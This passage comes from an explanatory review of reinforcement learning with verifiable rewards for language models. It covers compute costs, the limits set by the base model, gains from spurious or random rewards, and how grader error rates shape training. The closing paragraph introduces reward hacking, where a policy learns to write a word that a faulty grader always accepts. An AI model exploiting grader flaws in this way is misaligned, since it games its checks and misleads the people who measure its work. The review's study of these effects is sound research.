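Part of the explanation is that a model can learn little from each response. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information, even if the response is 10,000 tokens long, whereas in pre-training the model learns something from every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. This mainly limits the speed of learning rather than its ceiling, because sparse information can still favour the right policy.

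The early increases added little to total compute because companies started with very little reinforcement learning. Suppose pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1. Once both stages use 1 unit, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord reads a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as suggesting that the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that there might be room after GPT-5 for one more tenfold increase that added little to the total.

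Ord also estimates how much reinforcement-learning compute would have to grow to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. He assumes that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold. Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much less certain than his comparison of the two o1 charts. One of his two sources for the conversion is Jones, who measured agents playing Hex.

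### Replies to the cost argument

The most direct reply is that laboratories can switch to more efficient methods, and they have strong commercial reasons to find them. In the ScaleRL experiments, more precise arithmetic raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If 0.52 really was the original method's ceiling, no amount of extra compute would have achieved that. But the trend Ord describes may already include gains from better methods. If OpenAI improved its algorithm between o1 and o3, the chart combining them includes the benefit, and the returns to compute alone were even lower.

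Larger base models could also make reinforcement learning more productive. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with far less reinforcement-learning compute, and Tan and colleagues found that bigger models learn faster, though with a shrinking advantage. It is therefore risky to assume that pre-training and reinforcement learning substitute for each other at a fixed rate. A company that scales both may get more from each. But larger models also cost more to train and run, so scaling both does not eliminate the cost problem.

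It is also unclear how far evidence from a few benchmarks generalises. Ord relies heavily on AIME scores from one company, and he acknowledges that he cannot easily check the trend elsewhere because laboratories keep such data confidential. Percentage scores also measure ability unevenly, since the last few problems may be far harder than the rest. Tan and colleagues say they found no equivalent for large language models of the compute-based measure that Hilton and colleagues used in games. These limitations affect Ord's main comparison less than his wider conclusions, because both o1 charts use the same test.

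Meta's results do not contradict Ord, despite the company's much more optimistic tone, because predictable gains can be very expensive. To judge whether the gains were worth the cost, we would need to know the slope of Meta's line, the price of each step, and the gains from spending the same money on pre-training or longer responses.

### Why overall progress cannot settle the question

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, and the best score on it was still rising steadily in September 2026. If reinforcement learning had stopped improving models, we might expect this rise to slow.

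But the index compares finished models, and companies change many things between models. For Muse Spark, Meta rebuilt its pre-training over nine months and says it can now match the capabilities of its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta also scaled up reinforcement learning and developed a way for several agents to work on a problem in parallel. A higher overall score does not show how much each change contributed.

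The index could keep rising even if every reinforcement-learning run levelled off. ScaleRL approached a fitted ceiling of 0.61 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.71 with Scout. A company that used a larger model for each release would see steady progress even though each run had a ceiling. Jones found the same pattern in Hex.

A slowdown in the index could also be mistaken for a slowdown in reinforcement learning when the cause is weaker pre-training or a limit on what companies will spend on inference.

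To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a laboratory would have to test one base model at several points during that training, with the same limit on thinking each time. Meta's plots come fairly close, since they follow a single model through training. But on some tests the length of the model's responses changed during training, so the gains may partly reflect how long it was thinking.

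## Which limits other than the reward hold language models back?

A policy can only learn from a correct response if it produces one. If every attempt at a problem fails, even a perfect right-or-wrong grader provides nothing to reinforce. This is the support limit, named after the mathematical term for the set of outcomes that a distribution can produce.

A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on how many responses are sampled. Suppose training visits a problem ten times and samples 16 responses on each visit. If one response in 1,000 is correct, the policy has a 15% chance of ever producing a correct one. With 512 responses per visit, the chance is 99%. If only one response in 100,000 is correct, the chances are about 0.2% with 16 responses per visit and 5% with 512.

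Practice on other problems can make a model more likely to solve one it currently fails, because the same parameters produce all of its responses. Partial credit for a useful first step could also help.

### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every maths benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

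They also followed a single GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 training problems and 821 test problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

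After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. The model seems to have been fitting its particular training set, which a better grader might not fix.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because they are sensitive to changes on different problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%, because the model is now much less likely to solve the second problem even once in 256 attempts.

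Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a set of about 50 coding problems, a different trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved 19 of those 20.

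Several possible remedies did not close the gap. Raising the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 improved results slightly at large k, though that run had only 220 steps. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its responses were as varied as the starting model's, also helped a little. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

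Some of the starting models' late successes could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each piece of reasoning several times. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on 17,000 maths problems. When only the answer counted, the starting model caught up with the trained one, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The two models differed much less on MATH-500, and training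 brought no improvement on Minerva.

To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues had already removed the AIME 2024 problems that their starting model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. This left 18 problems, and the curves looked similar. They then read the successful responses to the hardest of these problems. The starting model had at least one valid solution to 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model to 4 of 6. These are tiny samples from a much smaller model. Wen and colleagues checked far more responses, but their judge can make mistakes, and a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly approves even one of 1,024 attempts.

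Guessing matters less in programming, where a response has to pass a set of tests, but the evidence there is still mixed. Yue and colleagues found that starting models caught up with the trained ones on coding too. Wen and colleagues found that two other trained models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1, could stay ahead of their shared starting model at large numbers of attempts. The training recipe therefore seems to matter, and the starting model's pass@k is not a strict upper bound.

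### New strategies, or rare ones made common?

Cheng and colleagues found gains and losses in the same model. They gave their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after training on maths:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
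| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The changes in pass@1024 on AIME are not statistically significant. Each comes from two problems, and most of those problems had between one and three correct responses out of 1,024. The perfect score on GPQA-Diamond before training is probably due in large part to guessing, because the questions are multiple-choice.

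The gain on BoxNet, a puzzle in which the model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is harder to dismiss. Pass@1024 rose by 17 points even though training included only maths. A Gemma model trained on the same maths problems became less accurate on BoxNet overall but solved more of the puzzles at least once. On one puzzle, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Its chance of success on that puzzle before training was almost certainly below 0.3%, so something it learned from maths must have carried over.

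Training can also eliminate a useful behaviour. Before training, the Qwen model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on both maths and code, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow. The reward may have contributed, though this is a guess. It was based on the share of ten tests that a program passed, and a slow program can still pass the easier ones.

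To see what had changed, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies, or "routes", in 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions. For example, checking every case and simplifying the problem algebraically count as different routes. The classifier was not given the name of the model that wrote each response. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on maths. On one coding question, the starting model used three routes, while all 16 responses from the trained model used the same efficient search.

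Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a route that did not appear in the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. This does not show that the routes were new. If the starting model uses a route 5% of the time, 16 responses have a 44% chance of missing it. A second batch of 16 from the starting model would also contain some routes missing from the first.

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory in which reinforcement learning creates no new strategies but can still increase or reduce the number of problems a model solves. In an idealised version, training keeps the strategies that the training problems favour most, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Suppose a model uses three strategies 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and training keeps only the last two. Their shares rise to 83% and 17%. The model is then more than three times as likely to solve a new problem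 that needs the third strategy, but it can no longer solve one that needs the first.

### Learning from a stronger model

Models of the same size can do much better when they learn from examples, so model size probably doesn't explain why these runs stop improving. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of their Qwen3 model to imitate 40,000 maths solutions written by a larger Qwen model. That copy scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, while the copy trained with 200 steps of reinforcement learning scored 33.1%. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts.

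This fits the support limit, because the stronger model supplies solutions that the smaller one would rarely produce. But the reinforcement-learning run may not have reached its ceiling after 200 steps. Imitation also lowered the Qwen3 model's score on LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 18.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 35.3%.

### Longer training and more attempts

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most runs are too short. The Nvidia model that levelled off after 3,000 steps came from ProRL, which trained for much longer and covered several subjects. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the models explored much. They reported new reasoning patterns, but also lower pass@k in some cases. Coverage tended to increase most where the starting model rarely succeeded, as with BoxNet.

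That model improved again with BroRL, which raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* gives results from a longer continuation:

| Training after step 3,000 | Extra hours | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
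| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 394 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

Both versions used the same reward, so the reward did not hold the model at about 62 in maths. The gains over a similar number of hours are small. The largest gain, in code, came only in the longest run, and there is no equally long run with 16 attempts to compare it with. The other changes to the recipe could also have contributed.

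More attempts help partly by finding rare successes, but Nvidia's researchers emphasise a different effect. Because probabilities must add up to 1, changing the probabilities of sampled responses also changes those of unsampled responses, some of which are correct. Their analysis finds that this can cancel the gains when groups of attempts are small, but that the total probability of correct responses rises when groups are large enough.

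More precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling in experiments by Khatri and colleagues, so the optimiser can hold a model back even when the grader is unchanged.

### Improvement from random rewards

If training mostly makes existing behaviour more common, an accurate reward may not always be necessary. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. They trained it for 300 steps with each of several rewards and measured the change on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%:

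| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward has a Youden's J of zero, yet it produced a gain almost three-quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards. An experimenter who tested a bad grader only on this model could easily conclude that the grader was good enough.

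Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, usually gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The Qwen model also gained much less on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended. On that test, rewards other than the correct one changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Part of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, even though it could not run the code. Those responses were more accurate than the rest. Training raised the share above 90%, even with random rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same instruction made Llama models much worse.

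This explains what changed, but not why random rewards would change it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Clipping favours responses that are already common | The gain disappears without clipping |
| The model has memorised the benchmark | The gain disappears on new problems |
| The model is already strong | Strong models from any family can gain, while weak ones do not |
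| The starting score was too low | The gain disappears with a better prompt before training |

Clipping limits how far a GRPO update can change a token's probability. With a typical upper limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Random rewards push each token up and down equally on average, so clipping could cause a net shift towards common behaviour. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, the steady improvement did not appear within 650 steps. But results without clipping varied greatly between runs, and some runs improved by chance. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they name clipping as the mechanism and say that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

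Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give a different account of how clipping works. They calculate a bound on the bias that clipping introduces and conclude that this bias is not a meaningful learning signal. They argue that clipping makes the model's responses less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. The model gives its most common answer more often, which should raise its score if that answer is usually right and lower it if the answer is usually wrong.

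This is one reason a model's strength might matter. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen. That seems to contradict the earlier Llama results, though some of Chen's models had learned from stronger ones, which might explain the difference. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models tended to benefit less from random rewards.

Memorisation plausibly explains much of the gain on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the benchmark had leaked into Qwen's training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The small gains on AIME 2025 fit this explanation well. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it cannot have been relying only on memorised answers. Memorisation of this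 benchmark also does not easily explain the gains in other model families.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt matters too. An OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of real problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens. A prompt can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

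The last explanation is that the model was better than its starting score suggested. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that trained models should at least beat the starting model with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same experiments by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. That is nearly as much as the model gained from 300 steps of training on random rewards.

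## How often do automatic graders err, and what do random errors do?

The random reward that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a Youden's J of zero. The graders people normally use for training are far more informative but still make many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi, who collected published error rates in their survey of 58 studies, report that the direction of the mistakes depends largely on what the grader checks and who wrote it.

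### Measured error rates

Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On maths problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Error rates also depend heavily on the grader's settings. Four configurations of widely used maths graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were all mathematically equivalent to the key. Such rules occasionally accept wrong answers too, and one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

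An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, can be much lower. If a policy is right 90% of the time, and the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, the false-negative rate is 10%, but 9 of every 19 rejected responses, or 47%, are correct.

Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. When researchers multiplied the number of tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, by 80, measured pass@k fell by as much as 28.9%. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a more thorough set rejected. But on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong, so the thorough tests made mistakes too. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In one set of software-repair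 tasks, 61.9% of these model-written tests rejected the correct repair.

Language models that judge answers tend to be too lenient, but there are exceptions. The table shows three graders for which Gupta and Joshi give both error rates. J is calculated from the other two columns.

| Grader | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
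| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The AceMath figures come from different data, in which the wrong answers were artificially corrupted, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

Almost all of these rates come from fixed collections of responses, and they can change a lot when the responses change. One grader that works without an answer key accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A J measured before training may therefore overstate the grader's accuracy later in training.

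### From error rates to a learning curve

*Rate or Fate?* analyzes random errors, where the grader accepts any wrong response with one fixed probability and rejects any correct response with another. It considers a single problem that the policy answers wrongly with probability p, and assumes small training steps and groups large enough for sampling noise to average out.

Since the share of correct responses is 1 − p, the average reward, FPR + J × (1 − p), can also be written as

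q = (1 − FNR) − J × p

Each reward is either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by σ. The average cancels when we compare the two kinds of response, whose rewards differ by J on average. This leaves

average advantage if correct − average advantage if wrong = J / σ

If the grader has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, and 60% of answers are wrong, then q is 0.48, σ is 0.50 and the gap is 1.4. With a perfect grader, the gap would be 2.0.

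The next step is to turn this gap into a change in p. The policy controls p through a number z, called the logit, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A wrong response, which occurs with probability p, moves z by its advantage times 1 − p. A correct response, which occurs with probability 1 − p, moves z by its advantage times −p. Averaged over both, z changes by −p(1 − p) × J/σ, times the learning rate η. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Putting the two together gives

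dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where t is the number of training steps. As long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the policy ends up always right.
- If J is 0, p has no systematic tendency to change.
- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the policy ends up always wrong.

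A grader with a J of 0.3 should therefore lead to the same endpoint as a perfect one, only more slowly. If p starts at exactly 1, no grader can change it, because of the support limit. Learning is also slow when the policy is nearly always wrong. With a perfect grader, learning is about a fifth as fast at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5.

### Why the last few errors take so long

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and σ is close to

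σ₀ = √(FNR × (1 − FNR))

because almost every answer is correct and the reward varies only when the grader rejects one by mistake. The equation simplifies to dp/dt ≈ −η(J/σ₀)p², and its solution after many steps is

p ≈ σ₀ / (ηJt)

A grader with an FPR and FNR of 0.1 each has J = 0.8 and σ₀ = 0.30, so σ₀/J is 0.375. A second grader, with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.4, has J = 0.4 and σ₀ = 0.49, so σ₀/J is 1.22. Training with the second grader therefore takes about 3.3 times as many steps to reach the same small error. Its halved J accounts for a factor of 2, and its higher FNR accounts for the rest.

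In this stage, halving the remaining error takes as many steps as all the training up to that point. A run with a noisy grader can therefore look flat for a long time without having reached a ceiling.

A grader with no false negatives avoids part of this slowdown. As the policy improves, σ keeps shrinking. Dividing by σ then makes the advantages larger, so the error falls in proportion to 1/t² instead of 1/t.

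### How a KL penalty changes the endpoint

The claim that noisy and perfect graders lead to the same endpoint fails if training includes a KL penalty. The calculation is simplest with rewards that have not been normalised. The best policy then multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's average reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Correct responses earn J more than wrong ones on average, so

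odds of a correct answer = starting odds × e^(J/β)

Suppose the policy starts with an accuracy of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and β is 0.25. With a perfect grader, the best policy multiplies these odds by e⁴ = 54.6, which raises accuracy to 85.8%. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.4, J is 0.4, so the best policy multiplies the odds by e^1.6 = 4.95 and reaches an accuracy of 35.5%. More training cannot close this gap, because each figure is the accuracy of the best policy for that grader.

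This ceiling is reward-limited, because a better grader would raise it by 50 points. But reducing β to 0.1 would raise it just as much, since J/β would be 4 again. Someone who saw this run level off at 35.5% could reasonably blame either the grader or the penalty.

GRPO's normalisation changes the numbers but does not remove the problem. In *Rate or Fate?*, any KL penalty makes p settle between 0 and its starting value when J is positive, at a level that depends on the grader. The penalty also keeps the policy from becoming completely wrong when J is negative.

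### Random errors on programming problems

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and reversed the graders' verdicts at random. They did five runs for each grader, each lasting 1,410 steps with no KL penalty. The model started at about 12.8% on 594 held-out problems.

| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
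| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results support the three regimes, and the collapse at J = −0.1 is especially clear. Part of that collapse may be due to the limit on response length. *Rate or Fate?* notes that a deteriorating model may write responses that exceed the limit. These receive no reward even if they would have been correct, which lowers J further.

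The experiment gives much weaker evidence about whether models trained with noisy graders eventually reach the same accuracy. After 1,410 steps, the run with J = 0.7 was 2.2 points behind the run with a perfect grader. It could have been approaching the same accuracy more slowly, or it could have had a lower ceiling. The researchers say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

Gupta and Joshi cite the two graders with J = 0.3 as evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. The difference between the two is 1.4 points, or about eight problems, and the paper shows its confidence intervals only as shaded bands around the learning curves. *Rate or Fate?* links the difference to its late-stage formulas, but those formulas predict a better result for the grader with no false negatives, which did worse.

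The full equation explains this better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the grader that makes only false negatives rewards about 4% of responses, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.6. The grader that makes only false positives rewards 74% of responses, and J/σ is 0.7. The equation predicts that the policy will learn faster with the second grader once it is right more than half the time. Random false positives may therefore do more harm than random false negatives only on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

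### The same error rate with different effects

Plesner and colleagues also tested random errors on their short Python problems, and they report how much the results varied between runs. In their main experiment, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they reversed every test result for all 16 responses with a fixed probability, so no problem's rewards were permanently reversed. The table compares Qwen3 8B's scores late in training, averaged over two fixed checkpoints, with the average of 0.890 from training without added errors.

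| Groups reversed | J | Runs | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

Reversing up to 20% of groups made little difference on average, though the intervals include losses of almost 3 points. The intervals are also too narrow, because they account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of the 90 test problems. When 50% of groups were reversed, where J is zero, the average fell to 0.355 and the four runs differed very widely.

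Reversing all the rewards in a group changes the sign of every advantage. In the earlier example with one correct response out of four, that response's advantage changes from +1.73 to −1.73. If 10% of groups are reversed, nine updates point the right way for every one that points the wrong way, so the average update is 80% of its normal size. If 40% are reversed, it is 20%. The loss of 8.4 points could therefore come from slower learning, especially since some runs were still improving after the last common checkpoint.

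A grader could also make its mistakes separately for each response, or for each test. Plesner and colleagues compared four versions, all with a 10% chance of reversing any given test result. These are the scores at the end of training for Qwen3 8B and for GLM4 9B, another open model:

| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all 16 responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
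| One test for all 16 responses | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that affected the whole group did less damage in both models than errors made separately on each response. Most of the versions had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but there is good reason to expect the pattern. If all 16 responses are correct, there is no update, and reversing all the rewards does not change that. If the grader errs separately on each response, there is an 81% chance that it rejects at least one. If it rejects exactly one, that correct response receives an advantage of −3.9, and the algorithm strongly reduces its probability. These errors average out over many groups, but they make the updates noisier.

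The grader might look less robust without two features of the experiment. The algorithm had no KL penalty, which removes one way for random errors to lower the endpoint. It also deducted 0.25 from the reward for responses without a proper code block, and the researchers never added errors to this penalty. Even the runs with 50% reversals peaked at an average of 0.599, up from 0.487 before training, and learning to format answers may explain much of this gain.

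Plesner and colleagues also varied the rates of false positives and false negatives independently, but this cannot show which errors are worse because they again made each decision once for a whole group. On its own, a false-positive decision gives every response full marks, and a false-negative decision gives every response zero. Either one removes all differences within the group, and both together reverse them. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a negligible effect of the formatting penalty.

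### Larger losses from random errors

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a maths training set. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. The model learned nothing when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for half of the questions, so its gain at 40% depended on the information left in the reward. Without that comparison, a Qwen model's high score might be weak evidence about the grader, because Shao and colleagues found large gains on this benchmark from entirely random rewards.

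Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. J was 0.4, so the simple theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. When Plesner and colleagues trained this model with clean rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 by the end of training, averaged over two runs. Llama's training may be less stable, in which case random errors could make an existing problem worse.

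El Mansouri and colleagues found a much wider range of losses. When they reversed rewards independently for each response, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that their runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. In a short additional test, restoring clipping raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so at least part of the loss seems to come from how this algorithm handles noise.

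Differences in setup could explain why these results differ. The main experiment by Plesner and colleagues used whole-group errors and no KL penalty, which is close to the mildest case. El Mansouri and colleagues had independent errors, which make updates noisier; a KL penalty, which can lower the level at which training settles; and a fixed budget, which can make slow learning look like a permanent loss. It is unclear how much each factor contributed, because nobody has varied them one at a time with the same model and training data.

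### Correcting for known error rates

An algorithm can adjust for error rates if they are known. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. One of them, backward correction, replaces each reward with (observed reward − FPR) / J, the formula that Wang, Liu and Li used in Atari games.

The correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it is a positive rescaling, which the group normalisation cancels. Cai and colleagues therefore omit the usual division by the group's standard deviation and use a fixed or slowly changing scale instead.

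The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR), and weights each accepted response by FNR and each rejected one by FNR − 1. With an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The grader accepts 80% of correct responses, so their average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. It accepts 10% of wrong responses, so their average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. On average, the update therefore leaves correct responses alone and makes wrong ones less likely, so it has the same direction as an update from clean rewards.

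A correction can raise the endpoint when there is a KL penalty. In the earlier example with a J of 0.4, dividing the rewards by J restores an average difference of 1 between correct and wrong responses, and the best accuracy returns to 85.8%. But dividing by a small J also magnifies every individual reward, which makes the updates noisier. This is probably why the backward correction worked less well when Cai and colleagues deliberately overestimated the error rates. The forward correction was much less sensitive to a wrong estimate.

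They also tried the forward correction on the natural errors of a rule-based maths grader. During training, they estimated the grader's false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks over five random seeds.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based grader | Language-model judge | Rule with rechecks | Rule with rechecks and correction |
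|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The corrected runs scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than runs with the uncorrected rule-based grader. Some of this gain may come from the new method of scaling the advantages rather than from correcting errors. This is more likely because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 31.9% with the forward correction even after the researchers added heavy errors that depended partly on the format of the answer, slightly more than its 31.6% with the ordinary algorithm and no added errors.

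All four models did worse when trained on the language-model judge than on the rule, and Llama finished below its starting score. For the two graders measured on MATH-500, the late-stage formula predicts that training on the judge takes about 2.2 times as many steps as training on the rule, but it does not predict a decline. If the judge in this experiment had similar error rates, something other than random errors probably contributed to these results.

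The two judges tested by Plesner and colleagues also suggest that error rates alone are not enough to predict how much a grader harms training. Both recognised more than 90% of the correct test results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The F1 score combines these two measures and is 1 for a perfect grader. The smaller judge's F1 was between about 0.72 and 0.85 during training. A grader that reversed 30% of results at random would have an F1 of about 0.76 if two-thirds of the results were passes. Yet reversing 30% of groups lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 2 points, while the smaller judge lowered its peak score by almost 20. The judge was tested in only one run, and reversing whole groups is an unusually mild kind of error, but the judge's mistakes may also have followed a pattern that the policy could learn.

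## What happens when errors follow a pattern the model can learn?

If a grader accepts every response that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to write that word. It cannot learn to exploit purely random grading errors, because its responses don't affect how likely they are.

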